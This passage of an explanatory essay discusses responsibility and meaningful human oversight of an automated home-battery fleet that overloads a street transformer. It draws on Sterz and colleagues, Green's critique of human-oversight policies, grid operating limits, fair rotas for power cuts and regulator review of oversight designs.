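Sterz and colleagues distinguish real options from "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The operator's button is a real option, because pressing it early enough would have saved the transformer. But she would have had to stop 10,000 batteries to protect a street she couldn't see. The button would be a pseudo-option if it took effect only after the batteries had finished charging at 3 a.m.

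Her job can also undermine the other conditions. Sterz and colleagues count it as a loss of self-control if the work is too dull to hold her attention. Her bonus creates a conflict like that of a hiring manager who must both pick the strongest candidates and check that the selection is fair. Even making her accountable could backfire, because if she has to write a report every time she stops the fleet, she may hesitate when she has only a suspicion.

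*Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than those with a meaningful choice. These feelings matched the philosophical conditions for responsibility, although feeling responsible doesn't prove that a person is responsible.

Nobody in the table clearly meets all four conditions. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to share responsibility if each meets the first three. For simplicity, their definition leaves out group responsibility, although they say it could be adapted. The transformer case needs that adaptation because the aggregator and the network company together had the power and the information to prevent the failure. It is more reasonable to hold them jointly responsible for not exchanging a list of addresses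 and transformer ratings than to conclude that nobody was responsible.

### Low bills, profit or security?

On most nights, the household can have a low bill, the aggregator can make a profit, and the system operator can keep the grid secure. When these aims conflict, somebody has to decide which comes first.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a self-driving car should always obey the traffic rules set by a public authority. They think it should sometimes also follow road users' unwritten conventions, but perhaps not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. Operating envelopes could serve as the grid's traffic rules, and households and aggregators could save or earn money within them.

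On the street, the batteries could then draw 200 − 70 = 130 kW, or 2.6 kW each. By 3 a.m. each would have taken in 5.2 kWh and would need another 4.8 kWh to fill up. If electricity costs 8 pence per kWh before 3 a.m. and 10 pence afterwards, the delay costs each household 9.6 pence a night, or £4.80 for all 50. If every night at 320 kW carries a 1 in 500 chance of a failure that costs £20,000, the expected loss is £40 a night, so the limit is worthwhile even if only money matters.

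But security shouldn't justify every limit. Suppose the network company allowed the batteries only 60 kW to avoid ever buying a larger transformer. Each battery would charge at 1.2 kW and take more than eight hours to fill, so the households would lose much of the benefit they had paid for. The company could call this a security measure when it was partly saving its own money. A regulator should be able to check how companies calculate their limits.

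Adding up harms also hides who suffers them. The man with the breathing machine gains nothing from cheap charging and could be harmed the most. The battery owners' contracts with the aggregator can't settle what the owners owe him, because he never agreed to those contracts.

The companies also need to know who can act while they disagree. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, explain that when several grid operators have to coordinate, operating rules name a lead operator in advance, for example according to the area. They also describe the last time to decide:

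last time to decide = deadline − time the action takes

If the transformer will become dangerously hot at 1:50 a.m., and contacting the aggregator and stopping the street's batteries takes 15 minutes, somebody has to decide by 1:35. A lead operator at the network company could stop the batteries and leave the argument about compensation until morning, but someone has to decide beforehand how much weight she should give each party's interests.

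### Who decides whose supply to cut?

The choice is harder when a grid is too short of power to supply everyone. A system operator can calculate how many megawatts to disconnect, but who should lose power is a question of fairness. Knowing how to run a grid doesn't qualify anyone to answer it alone.

Britain's Electricity Supply Emergency Code deals with long shortages by dividing customers into groups, which network companies disconnect in turn. It protects some essential sites, such as major hospitals. Software could carry out a plan like this, but a company shouldn't let it choose the groups by minimising lost income. Software that did so might disconnect the same poor neighbourhoods every time because they buy the least electricity.

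A fixed rota for power cuts treats people equally but can't take account of someone who is in unusual danger that night. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a similar dilemma for judges and social workers, who must apply the same rules to everyone and also respond to individual circumstances. A grid operator who is allowed to skip a street could protect a man who relies on a breathing machine, but she could also use that discretion to favor her friends.

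A public authority could reasonably set the rota and the exemptions after hearing from the people affected. The operator could depart from the rota to prevent an immediate danger to life, but would have to record her reason and justify it later. If frequency is collapsing, only exemptions already in the relay settings can help.

### Green's objection

If a regulator responded to the transformer failure by requiring every fleet to have a person on duty with a stop button, the aggregator would not have to change anything, because it already had such a person. Another street could then lose power the same way.

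Green thinks that requirements for human oversight often fail like this. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms and compared them with research on how people use such systems. Most of the evidence suggested that people can't supervise the systems as the policies require. For example, police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States did override their software, but often to detain people it had recommended releasing.

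Green argues that these policies can therefore do harm, by making a flawed system look safe enough to use and by moving the blame from the leaders who chose it to staff who have little power over it. Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

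The aggregator's operator could get the same treatment. Investigators would find that she had a stop button and didn't press it. The aggregator could discipline her for human error and keep using the same software.

Green's evidence comes mainly from decisions about people, such as bail and arrests, though he thinks much of his analysis also applies outside government. It is a weak guide to how often a trained engineer would miss a problem she can check against a meter. But his argument about blame doesn't depend on a high error rate, because he thinks even reliable human oversight would make leaders less accountable for choosing a bad system. The operator on the night shift is also in a worse position than most of the people he discusses, because nothing on her screen could reveal the overload.

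However, he uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. His objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on the night-shift operator alone, but it doesn't count against control through advance settings, such as a limit that a planner sets for the street months ahead.

### What can others do that one supervisor can't?

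Shared responsibility is one reply to Green, but it can also let each party blame the other three. To prevent that, the companies need separate duties that an outsider can check:

- The aggregator tells the network company where its batteries are.
- The network company's planner sets a limit for each transformer and sends it to the aggregator.
- The developer makes the software obey that limit, and charge slowly if no limit arrives.
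- The aggregator's operator investigates any street that exceeds its limit.
- The household states how much charge it needs and can override the software within the limit.

If a transformer failed, investigators could find out which of these duties someone had neglected, so they would have less reason to blame whoever was on shift.

Designers can make the operator's duty manageable by showing her the overloaded streets instead of one total for the fleet. Mussi and colleagues recommend an active role, in which a person directs AI agents instead of only watching them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of interfaces and jobs. It notes that designers may not be able to stop someone with conflicting interests from supervising badly, though satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. The aggregator can remove one such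 conflict by no longer tying the operator's bonus to trading profits.

Green would require a government agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm for important decisions and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency couldn't start using the algorithm until its justification had passed a public review. For a private aggregator, an energy regulator could do the review. The regulator could overload ten simulated streets and count how many the operator found. She couldn't identify any of them with only the fleet's total on her screen. The regulator would then refuse to count her as a safeguard, and the aggregator would have to add street limits before launching the fleet.

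Such reviews take time and money, and regulators can miss things too. Spain's official voltage rules, for example, failed in 2025. Fully reviewing every software update would be excessive for a fleet of 50 batteries, so regulators could reserve full reviews for changes that might shift a lot of power at once or overload local equipment.

A review can't anticipate everything, so a fleet still needs someone who can respond to surprises. Mussi and colleagues say it is still an open question how far human oversight is feasible in practice. It is more likely to be feasible if the problems that reach the operator are few and specific. Suppose the network company lowers the street's limit to 100 kW during a heatwave, which leaves 30 kW for the batteries, or 0.6 kW each. If a software fault keeps them charging at 5 kW each, the operator should get an alarm that names the street and be able to stop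 those 50 batteries without affecting the other 9,950.
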